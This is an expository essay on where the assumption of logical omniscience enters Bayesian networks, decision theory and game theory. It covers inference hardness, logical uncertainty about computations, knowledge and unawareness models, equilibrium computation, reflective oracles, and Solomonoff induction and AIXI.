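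We assume logical omniscience when we treat a person as knowing everything that a Bayesian network's probability tables imply. The Markov condition also relies on this assumption, and it can fail for a person who is unsure of the result of a computation.

### From the tables to the answers

A network's tables determine the probability of every variable given any set of observations, much as axioms determine their theorems. But a person can write down all the tables without knowing what they imply. This doesn't matter for the commuter's network, which is small. The probabilities in larger networks can be far too hard to work out. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that computing exact probabilities in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard.

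The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Take the formula (x or y) and (not-x or y).

1. The letters x and y each become a variable with no parents and a probability of 1/2, like a fair coin.
2. Each part in brackets, called a clause, becomes a variable whose parents are the letters in it. Its table contains only 1s and 0s, because the values of the letters settle whether the clause is true.
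3. An output variable has the two clauses as its parents. It is true when both clauses are true and false otherwise.

The two coins can land in four ways, each with probability 1/4:

| x | y | x or y | not-x or y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | False | False |
| False | True | True | True | True |
| False | False | False | True | False |

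The output is true in two of the four rows, so its probability is 1/2. The table also shows that the formula is logically equivalent to y, so someone who learns that the output is true should become certain of y and keep a credence of 1/2 in x. Each entry in the network is trivial, but she must have noticed the equivalence to have the right credences.

For a formula with n letters, the output has probability k/2^n, where k is the number of assignments of "true" and "false" that make the formula true. This probability is above 0 exactly when the formula can be true. For a formula with many clauses, a chain of "and" variables with two parents each computes the output, because a single variable with a hundred parents would need a table with 2^100 rows. The whole network is then only about as long as the formula. A fast method for computing probabilities in every network would therefore quickly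 determine whether any such formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

So a person whose credences matched every network of this kind would know which formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. Garber's physicist has the same kind of omniscience. Anyone could in principle add up the probabilities of all the combinations, so this is Hacking's case of a known algorithm that takes too much work to carry out.

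An exact probability also reveals how many assignments make the formula true. Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, consider networks with only two layers, in which fair coins are the parents of variables that each compute an "or". Deciding whether a probability in such a network exceeds a given threshold is still PP-hard. PP is a class of problems at least as hard as NP, and a typical problem in it is to decide whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true.

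Each clause in the worked example has two letters, and a computer can quickly determine whether a formula of this type has a working assignment. But *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) shows that even estimating the number of working assignments is intractable for most of the restricted types of formula it studies. A reasoner may therefore easily see that something is possible but have no feasible way to estimate how probable it is.

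### Settling for an approximate answer

People rarely need exact probabilities, but even approximating them in a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general. Dagum and Luby proved this in 1993, in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*. Their proof covers both absolute approximations, which must be within a fixed distance of the correct probability, and relative approximations, which must be within a fixed factor of it.

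A relative approximation would settle the original logical question. It estimates k/2^n to within a fixed factor, and any multiple of 0 is 0, so the estimate is above 0 only if the formula can be true.

Absolute approximations are easy to find as long as nobody has observed anything. A program can toss the network's coins 10,000 times and count how often the output is true, and the result will almost always be within 0.02 of the correct probability. Observations can make this method useless. Suppose a lamp is wired to a coin called z, to the coins for a formula's letters and to ten spare coins. It lights up in two cases:

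- z lands heads and the formula is true.
- z lands tails and every other coin lands heads.

When the lamp is on, the probability that z landed heads depends on k, the number of assignments that make the formula true. The spare coins can land in 1,024 ways, so there are 1,024k ways for the lamp to be on with z heads, and only one with z tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1,024k / (1,024k + 1), which is 0 if the formula cannot be true and more than 0.999 if it can. Even an estimate that might be wrong by 0.49 would show whether the formula can be true. Tossing coins and waiting for the lamp to light does not help when the formula is long, because the lamp may almost never light.

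According to *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, a textbook chapter, approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard for any permitted error below 0.5. This leaves almost no room for improvement, because always answering 0.5 already guarantees an error of at most 0.5. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a fast randomized algorithm with a high chance of a good approximation would lead to fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, which complexity theorists do not expect to exist.

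These results concern the worst case, and many networks are much easier. For example, exact inference is tractable when no two variables are connected by more than one route, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and no variable has more than a fixed number of parents. The commuter's network doesn't meet the first condition, because a storm can make her late in two ways, but it is still easy to solve because it has only four variables. More generally, exact methods can be efficient when a network has few interconnections.

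The difficulty of approximation also depends on the numbers in the tables. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An optimal approximation algorithm for Bayesian inference*, attribute the hardness to networks that allow probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They found a fast randomized algorithm for relative approximations that works when, for each value of a variable, the highest probability in the table divided by the lowest is not too large. In the commuter's network, this ratio is 0.4 / 0.04 = 10 for a flooded road. The clause variables in Cooper's proof don't meet the condition, because their tables contain 0s. Huggins concludes that determinism is the main source of difficulty, and adds that some questions about a network may be tractable when others are not.

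Inference is often manageable when a network represents weather or disease, where most connections are noisy. It becomes hard when the network contains long chains of exact rules, such as those representing a Rube Goldberg machine or a computer program. Bayesian networks are therefore least realistic as models of a person's beliefs when her uncertainty is logical.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows how this can affect decisions. An investor may understand how a firm's accounts, managers and auditors produce a public statement, and still not know how likely that statement would be if the firm were in trouble. Liu represents the process as a circuit that combines random bits by exact rules, much like the networks in Cooper's proof. If one action is best whatever the state of the firm, the investor can take it and ignore the statement. Otherwise, no fast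 algorithm finds the best action for every such process, assuming that some problems in PP have no fast algorithm.

Accepting a slightly worse decision does little to make the computation easier. Suppose the investor gets $10 for the right choice between buying and selling, and $2 for the wrong one. Always buying guarantees her at least a fifth of the best expected payoff. Liu's theorem implies that no fast deterministic method can guarantee a larger share after every possible statement, unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. The problem is easier if the method may sometimes fail and the number of possible statements is limited, because a program can then simulate the process many times and learn from the results.

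Soares and Fallenstein's claim that Bayesian networks assume omniscience is correct for one use of them. An economist who uses a network to describe someone's credences assumes that the person knows every probability it fixes, just as a game theorist may assume that players know an equilibrium nobody has computed. But the diagram and tables don't themselves require omniscience, so an engineer can use the same network to store information and run a program that returns a range or a rough estimate.

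### Two calculators with the same problem

The Markov condition creates a separate difficulty, which can arise in a network with only a few variables. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a proposal about rational choice, Yudkowsky (2010) describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose someone knows the exact physical state of each calculator but has not worked out the product. She has narrowed it down to 669186 or 669168 and gives each a credence of 0.5.

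In a network of physical causes, the starting state of each calculator is the parent of what its display shows. Neither display is a descendant of the other, and she knows the starting states. The Markov condition therefore requires her to treat the displays as independent. She obviously should not:

| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Her credence | Credence if the displays were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
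| 669186 | 669186 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 669168 | 669168 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 669186 | 669168 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 669168 | 669186 | 0 | 0.25 |

If somebody tells her what the calculator in Mongolia shows, she will at once be certain what the one on Neptune shows. Nothing has to travel between them for this to happen. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which puts the calculators on Mars and Venus, compares them to two envelopes posted from Earth. A person who opens one can learn what is in the other. But the contents of the envelopes have a common physical cause that she has not observed, whereas she has observed every relevant physical cause of the displays.

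An omniscient agent never has this problem. It knows that the product is 669186, so it has a credence of 1 that each display shows that number. Its credence that both do is also 1, as independence requires. The Markov condition holds for this agent only because it has no uncertainty about the product.

The person's tables are wrong about the calculators. Given a working calculator's starting state, the chance that it shows 669186 is 1, and with that entry in both tables the condition would hold for her too. But she cannot enter the right number without first doing the multiplication, and the network cannot represent her uncertainty until she does.

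She could instead draw an arrow from the display in Mongolia to the one on Neptune. The network would then accurately summarize her credences. With enough arrows, a Bayesian network can fit any set of credences. But many people also use the arrows to represent causes, and this one would falsely imply that someone could change the display on Neptune by repainting the one in Mongolia.

Causal networks make such predictions through interventions. The standard method, described in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, sets a variable to a chosen value and deletes the rule that made it depend on its parents. Suppose the commuter switches off her own power at the fuse box. In her network, this deletes the arrow from the storm to the power cut, so her credence in a flooded road stays at 0.112, whereas finding the power off would have raised it to 0.24. The Markov condition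 therefore fails for the person with the calculators when the arrows represent physical causes. This does not show that Bayesian networks in general assume omniscience, but it covers the networks people use to reason about the effects of actions.

### Adding a variable for the answer

Yudkowsky's solution is to add a variable for the output of the abstract computation, here the product of 678 and 987, and make it a parent of both displays. The person gives each of the two candidates a probability of 0.5, and each display shows whichever is correct. The displays are therefore certain to match even before the person knows the product, but they are independent given the product, so the Markov condition holds again.

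The new variable behaves much like an ordinary hidden cause. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines three slightly unreliable calculators computing 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. Suppose these are the only possible answers, both are initially equally likely, and each calculator independently has a 0.9 chance of being right. The probability of these readings is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the answer is 56,088, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it is 56,086. Credence in 56,088 should therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

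A person can also learn about the new variable just by thinking. The product of 678 and 987 must end in 6, because their last digits multiply to 8 × 7 = 56. This rules out 669168, so she can now be certain of both displays without looking at either. A network of physical causes could not represent this discovery, because she already knew every physical fact in it.

But it is unclear what the parents of the new variable should be. The product of 678 and 987 equals 678 × 900 plus 678 × 87, so these two smaller products could be its parents. It also equals 678 × 1,000 minus 678 × 13, so those two could be its parents instead. In physics, causes come before their effects, which helps determine the direction of the arrows. Arithmetic has no such order, since 678 × 987 = 669,186 and 669,186 ÷ 987 = 678 express the same relation. Yudkowsky accepts that Bayesian networks are poorly suited to representing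 mathematical proofs and that some arrows would be ad hoc. His earlier post also lists computations that depend on other computations as one of the gaps in the theory.

This question does not arise if the variable has no parents, as in the calculator example. That works for a single product but fails once the network also contains a variable for 678 × 988, because the two answers must differ by exactly 678, and a person may know this without knowing either answer. If the network includes enough of these relations to keep her credences consistent, computing what it implies may again be intractable.

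Another difficulty is deciding when two programs should share a variable. Soares and Fallenstein ask what to do about a program that runs the same algorithm in another language, or one that does the same thing only 98% of the time. The first case seems easy, and so does the second if the other 2% is random error, which the display's table can include. But the two programs may differ on particular inputs. Someone who knows the program and the input then has to find out whether that input is one of the exceptions, which may be as hard as running the program.

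No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they give the same output. Suppose one program prints 7, and another runs an arbitrary program P and then prints 7. They have the same output exactly when P stops, so a general method for comparing programs would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can therefore draw the arrows correctly in every case. A bounded agent would also have to be uncertain about the diagram itself, and adding one variable for each computation does not explain how it could be.

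It is also hard to say what an intervention on the new variable means. Someone can cut the power or break a calculator, but nobody can change the product of 678 and 987. The network still lets us set the product to 669168, and then predicts that both displays will show that number, but it does not determine what happens to the rest of arithmetic. Since 678 × 986 is 668508, and adding 678 gives 669186, at least one other fact has to change if the product does. The person who draws the network decides which facts stay fixed by choosing where to put the arrows.

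The choice matters because functional decision theory, proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), uses interventions on such variables to choose actions. Counterpossibles are statements about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) discusses two ways to define them, graphical models and searches for proofs. Assigning a probability to each possible product lets a person work out how confident to be in the displays, but not what else would change if the product were different.

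## Where does game theory make the assumption?

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of six-sided cells. Each player owns two opposite edges and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. The mathematician John Nash proved in the late 1940s that the first player can always win. The argument is short:

1. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so the game cannot end in a draw.
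2. In a finite game with no draws, no chance and no hidden information, one of the players has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does.
3. Suppose the second player has it. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow the second player's strategy herself. If the strategy ever calls for the cell she has already filled, she places a stone anywhere else. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so she would win too.
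4. They cannot both win, so the winning strategy belongs to the first player.

The proof doesn't show what the strategy is. Computers have found winning strategies for small boards, but nobody knows one for large boards. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

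The rules of Hex determine which moves win, and game theory usually assumes that players know everything that follows from the rules. Many real players use a swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's opening stone. If both players were logically omniscient, the second player would always win under this rule, because they would know whether to swap. The rule makes the game fairer for people because they often can't tell whether an opening wins.

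### Knowledge as a set of states

Robert Aumann brought the standard model of players' knowledge into game theory in 1976. The model has a set of states, each of which settles everything relevant to the game. It divides these states into cells for each player, who cannot tell apart the states in the same cell. An event is a set of states, and K(E) is the set of states in which the player knows that the event E has happened. A state belongs to K(E) when the player's cell containing that state lies entirely inside E.

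Suppose someone rolls a die, tells Ann whether the number is odd or even, and tells Bob whether it is above 3. Ann's cells are {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Let E be the event that the number is not 5. Ann knows E when the number is 2, 4 or 6, and Bob knows it when the number is 1, 2 or 3. K(E) is also a set of states, so the model can represent knowledge about knowledge. Neither of Bob's cells lies inside {2, 4, 6}, so Bob never knows that Ann knows E.

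Logical omniscience follows by the same steps as in Hintikka's account, with a player's cell replacing the worlds open to her. Two properties of K express it. Monotonicity means that if E lies inside F, then K(E) lies inside K(F). Necessitation means that K(Ω) = Ω, where Ω is the set of all states, so every player knows Ω in every state.

The sentences "the first player can win at Hex on a board with 19 rows" and "0 = 0" are both true in every state, so in this model they are the same event, Ω. A player therefore cannot know one without knowing the other. A modeller could give up necessitation and let K(Ω) be smaller than Ω, but then the player would not know that 0 = 0 in states outside K(Ω).

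Game theory assumes that whether a player knows a sentence depends only on the set of states in which the sentence is true. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) trace the use of states in place of sentences to a correspondence that the mathematician Marshall Stone proved in 1936. They note that this correspondence removes the need to model language directly for a single agent who is logically omniscient and aware of every possible event.

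### Can the model represent unawareness?

Economists noticed a related limit when they tried to model people who never think of a possibility. Someone signing a contract for a new house may never have considered that city regulations could forbid his planned driveway. He doesn't know that they forbid it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. This cannot happen in Aumann's model, where a player who does not know an event always knows that she does not know it.

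Some economists therefore let the sets of states that a player considers possible overlap, so these sets no longer partition the states. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates this with Sherlock Holmes and Watson. If a man had broken in during the night, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had broken in, the cat would have howled. Watson hears neither sound. Holmes concludes that there was no intruder, but Watson draws no conclusion and still considers it possible that the intruder was a man, that it was a dog, or that there was none. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge.

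Dekel and colleagues argue that such models still cannot represent unawareness properly. They write U(E) for the set of states in which someone is unaware of E, and propose three requirements:

- Someone who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
- Someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

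Suppose a person is unaware of E. The third requirement implies that she is also unaware of the event U(E), and the first then implies that she does not know that she does not know U(E). Under the second requirement, she cannot know U(E) in any state, so "she does not know U(E)" is true in every state and is therefore the event Ω. It follows that she does not know Ω. If necessitation holds, this is impossible, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. If only monotonicity holds, someone who does not know Ω cannot know any smaller event either, so a person who is unaware of anything knows nothing.

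Giving up both properties is not enough. Dekel and colleagues add a fourth requirement, that someone who is aware of a claim should know obvious truths about it, such as that the claim implies itself. In a standard state space, all these obvious truths are the same event, Ω. A person who is unaware of one event must then be unaware of every event and know nothing.

Not everyone accepts that this rules out standard models. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard state spaces may well be adequate for two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard space but revises necessitation. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, instead generalise the state-space model so that several people can be unaware of different things while their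 knowledge keeps strong properties.

None of this solves the problem of Hex, because a player who wonders which opening wins is aware of the question and knows that she doesn't know the answer. She lacks a deduction. The story of Watson arguably confuses this with unawareness, since he could be well aware that dogs bark at burglars and still not draw the conclusion. Galanis's *Unawareness of Theorems* connects the two by studying people who are otherwise rational but make mistakes in reasoning because they are unaware of a theorem. This covers someone who has never thought of a useful lemma, but not someone who is considering a conjecture she cannot prove.

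The model of Guerdjikova and colleagues also separates full awareness from logical omniscience. One agent describes the price of oil in steps of $10 and the other in steps of ¥100, which the paper sets equal to $15. "Between ¥500 and ¥700" therefore means between $75 and $105. The first agent can't express that range exactly, only approximate it with a narrower one, $80 to $100, or a wider one, $70 to $110. An agent may also be unaware that the price can fall below zero. But each agent treats logically equivalent sentences of its own language as the same, so the model keeps omniscience while dropping full awareness.

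*Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) shows that a player who does not know Ω cannot know that she does not know it. The paper assumes monotonicity and that whatever a player knows is true, but it does not assume necessitation. Suppose a player knew that she did not know Ω. Since whatever she knows is true, she would not know Ω. But the event that she does not know Ω is a subset of Ω, so by monotonicity she would also know Ω, which is a contradiction.

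The proof supports a narrower claim than Rathke's interpretation, which is that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. Knowing Ω means knowing what is true in every state, which is different from knowing which state is actual. In Aumann's model, Ann always knows Ω and knows that she knows it. After hearing that the die shows an even number, she also knows that she does not know everything about the roll.

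### Best replies and common knowledge

Game theorists use these models to work out what rational players would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the usual definition: a player is rational in a state if, by her own probabilities, no available choice has a higher expected utility than the one she makes. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 3 if she plays "up" and he plays "left", 1 if she plays "down" and he plays "right", and nothing otherwise. If Ann gives each of Bob's moves a probability of 1/2, "up" has an expected utility of 1.5 and "down" has 0.5, so she is rational if she plays "up".

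The calculation takes no effort with two choices. But a strategy for Hex must specify a reply to every position that could arise, and the definition requires the best of all such strategies, however long it takes to find. The models allow irrational players, such as Bob in one of the encyclopedia's examples, who chooses badly in two of the six states. But the models cannot represent a player who chooses badly because he has not finished working out the consequences of what he knows.

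Many arguments also assume common knowledge of rationality, which means the players are rational, know that they all are, know that they all know it, and so on without end. Suppose each of many players picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. The average cannot exceed 100, so nobody should pick above 67. If everyone knows this, nobody should pick above 45, and the next step lowers the limit to 30. Common knowledge of rationality lets players continue until only 0 is left.

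In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the average first choice was about 37. Players who chose high numbers may still have seen the argument, because someone who follows every step but doubts that the others will should pick a number well above 0. The prediction of 0 requires that every player can make the deductions and is sure that everyone else can too.

Backward induction uses the same idea in games where players move in turn. Suppose two players alternately take one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player facing one, two or three matches can win at once. A player facing four loses, because every move leaves the opponent with one, two or three. Five, six and seven are therefore winning positions, eight is losing, and so on up to a pile of any size. Someone who spots the pattern can play perfectly with a million matches. The method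 also solves Hex in principle, but nobody has found a pattern, and even on a board with 11 rows there are more than 10^57 ways to leave each cell empty or fill it with one of two colours. (Deciding what to believe after an opponent makes a move that no rational player would make is a further problem, which concerns counterfactuals.)

Some results also depend on players' knowledge of their own beliefs. In 1987, Aumann proved that if rational players start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality, their play forms a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by always replacing one move with another. Lederman shows in *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* that this result can fail if a player is not quite fully aware of their own beliefs.

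In his example, three states are equally likely. Ann always knows the state, and plays "up" in the first and third and "down" in the second. Bob's payoffs are as follows:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays up | 0 | 2 |
| Ann plays down | 3 | 0 |

In the second state, Bob knows where he is. In the first, he thinks he could be in the first or the second, and in the third, he thinks he could be in the second or the third. When he is unsure, he gives each of Ann's moves a probability of 1/2, so "left" is worth 1.5 to him and "right" is worth 1. In the second state, "left" is worth 3. He therefore always plays "left" and averages 1, although always playing "right" would average 4/3.

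Bob's mistake resembles Watson's. If he noticed that he was unsure, he could conclude that he was not in the second state, where he would have been certain. Players in Aumann's model can't make this mistake, because they always know their own cell.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has one if players may use mixed strategies, meaning that they choose between moves at random with fixed probabilities. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

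As with Hex, proving that a Nash equilibrium exists is different from finding one. In 2005 and 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg, Christos Papadimitriou, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, even with two players.

Problems in the class PPAD are like finding the end of a path through a building. Each room has at most one door in and at most one door out, and the search starts in a room with a way out but no way in. The path can't return to an earlier room, because that room would need an extra door in. The building is finite, so the path must end. But a short description can define a building with 2^100 rooms, and walking to the end may take far too long. A fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

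Problem size here means the size of the full payoff table. For games like matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, there are fast methods even for large tables. These methods do not help with Hex, because a table listing every strategy would be far too large to write down. So a player may fail to find an equilibrium either because a few short rules define an enormous game or because the payoffs are hard to reason about even when they are all written out. Checking a proposed equilibrium against a written table is easy, so a player can quickly recognise an equilibrium she could never have found.

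A common reply is that nobody needs to find an equilibrium by deduction. Nash suggested in his 1950 thesis that large populations might reach one as people gradually learn which moves work best, without knowing the whole game or doing complicated reasoning. John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to animal conflict in 1973, with natural selection in place of reasoning. If aggressive animals do better when they are rare and worse when they are common, their share of the population can settle at an equilibrium without any animal calculating it.

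This reply shows that the definition of equilibrium does not itself assume omniscience. Soares and Fallenstein's claim about game theory is right for Aumann's models and for arguments in which players deduce what to do, but it is too strong for theories that treat equilibrium as the outcome of a process.

The reply does not remove the problem of computation. Any simple learning rule that always reached a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds could be run on a computer to find equilibria quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists. Lloyd Shapley described a game in 1964 in which players who always choose the best reply to their opponent's average past play keep cycling and never settle. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found in 2000 that players can reach correlated equilibrium, on average over time, by switching more often to moves they regret not having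 made. Economists can therefore drop most of the deduction if they accept correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker prediction than Nash equilibrium.

### Players who predict each other

Players may also learn by forming beliefs about each other's strategies and updating them by Bayes's theorem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if such players repeat the same game indefinitely, and each always chooses a best reply to her beliefs, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. They do not need to know each other's payoffs. The main condition is that each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", a positive probability, however small, for the strategies the others are actually using.

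The condition is much harder to meet than it looks, because the other players are also choosing best replies to their own beliefs. A player has to start with a set of strategies that includes whatever a player like herself would do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where this works, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose each player believes that the others will cooperate until some fixed round or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. The best reply to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, so the set of these strategies meets the requirement.

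This no longer holds once we add just one more strategy, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who thinks her opponent may be using it has a reason to cooperate again after both have defected, in the hope of restoring cooperation. No strategy in the set ever does that, so her best reply is outside the set.

Including every computable strategy does not help either. Suppose some program could learn to predict every computable opponent in matching pennies. An opponent could run the same program, see what it predicts, and show the other side of the coin. This opponent is computable too, and the program is always wrong about it. A player who can predict every computable strategy therefore cannot be using a computable strategy herself. If two players try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating her, and neither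 ever finishes.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p, and no if the program outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p. If the probability of outputting 1 is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The programs can use random numbers and consult the oracle, so some questions are about the oracle's own answers.

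Such questions would normally lead to paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is more than 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer no and q should be 0.
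- If q is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes and q should be 1.
- If q is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so the oracle must answer this question by tossing a fair coin. The oracle's randomness also produces mixed strategies. To choose between heads and tails, a player can build a program that outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 when heads has the higher expected value and below 1/2 when tails does. The player then asks the oracle whether that probability is above or below 1/2. If heads and tails are equally good, the oracle may randomise, with whatever probabilities keep the players' predictions of each other correct.

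Players with access to the same oracle have a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the set. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they give a solution. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over this set of strategies come to play close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the play of those who care very little about future rounds approaches a fair coin toss.

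The result is weaker when the players do not know the game. A player who thinks that an untried move might be disastrous may never try it and so never learn that it is the best. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who do this explore enough to end up making nearly best replies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related oracle to give a grain of truth to agents whose models of the universe include agents like themselves.

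Several earlier theorems seemed to rule out any such solution. John Nachbar proved that in many games, no set of strategies can satisfy all four of a group of reasonable conditions. One condition is that for every strategy that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that makes only moves to which the randomising one gives at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their set does not meet this condition. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that players fail to learn an equilibrium if small random amounts are added to their payoffs, because two moves are then almost never exactly equal in value and a rational player has no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their payoffs must be computable, which excludes arbitrary random amounts, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two moves are exactly equal in value.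 Their theorem therefore excludes Foster and Young's case and does not show that players could learn an equilibrium in it.

The oracle also brings back most of the omniscience that the Hex example showed to be unrealistic. A program could search every possible continuation of a Hex game and output 1 if a given opening wins and 0 if it does not. On a large board the search would take longer than the age of the universe, but it would eventually stop, and its output is certain, so the oracle must give the right answer at once. The same applies to Savage's remote digit of pi and to every other question that a computer could settle with unlimited time.

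The oracle's answers are less informative about programs that might never stop. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and output 1 if it found one. If no such number exists, the program runs forever and the oracle may answer either way, so its answer does not reveal whether the search would end. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem. They also show that a computer can approximate one such oracle with a series of guesses that approach the right answers, but can never determine how close the current guess is.

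Wyeth and colleagues raise the further difficulty that all the players must use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, and they can differ on questions whose answers the rules don't fix, so players with different oracles could mispredict each other in exactly the cases that matter. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify assuming a shared oracle in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Other models limit the players instead, by reducing their payoffs for the computation they use or letting them read each other's programs.

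## Why is the assumption an obstacle to a theory of learning for an agent inside its world?

Two players who try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulation contains the other. A single agent can have the same problem when it tries to learn about a world that includes it. The standard ideal theory of learning avoids this problem by placing the agent outside the world and giving it unlimited time to compute. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) asks how the theory would have to change if the agent were inside the world.

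### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In Solomonoff induction, the agent sees one bit (a 0 or a 1) each turn and gives a probability that the next bit will be a 1. The method has four steps:

1. Every hypothesis is a computer program that outputs a sequence of bits. The agent considers all possible programs.
2. A program that is n bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. This builds in Ockham's preference for simple explanations.
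3. When a bit arrives, the agent discards every program that outputs a different bit at that point, or no bit at all.
4. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight on programs that output a 1 next.

Here is a miniature version with only four programs:

| Output of the program | Length | Starting weight | Share after seeing 0 | Share after seeing 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
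| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 … | 3 bits | 4/32 | 4/7 | 4/5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 3 bits | 4/32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 … | 4 bits | 2/32 | 2/7 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 … | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/7 | 1/5 |

After one 0, the agent gives a probability of 2/7 to the next bit being 1. After two 0s, it gives 1/5. If a 1 then arrives, only the longest program is left.

The full version is guaranteed to make only a limited number of bad predictions if a program generates the sequence. Suppose the program is 100 bits long. The agent never discards this program, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence never falls below 2^−100. Each time the agent gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the sequence so far at least halves. This can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable process with random elements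 generates the bits, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

To discard the right programs, the agent has to know what every program outputs, including which programs will never output another bit. A general method for recognising such programs would solve the halting problem, so no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The agent is uncertain only about which program it is watching. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to every button.

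AIXI, which Marcus Hutter published in 2000, adds actions and rewards. Each turn, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and output its observations and rewards, and they have the same weights as before. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of turns, assuming that on each later turn it will choose the best action given what it has received by then. Every environment that AIXI considers is computable, but AIXI itself is not, so none of those environments could contain it.

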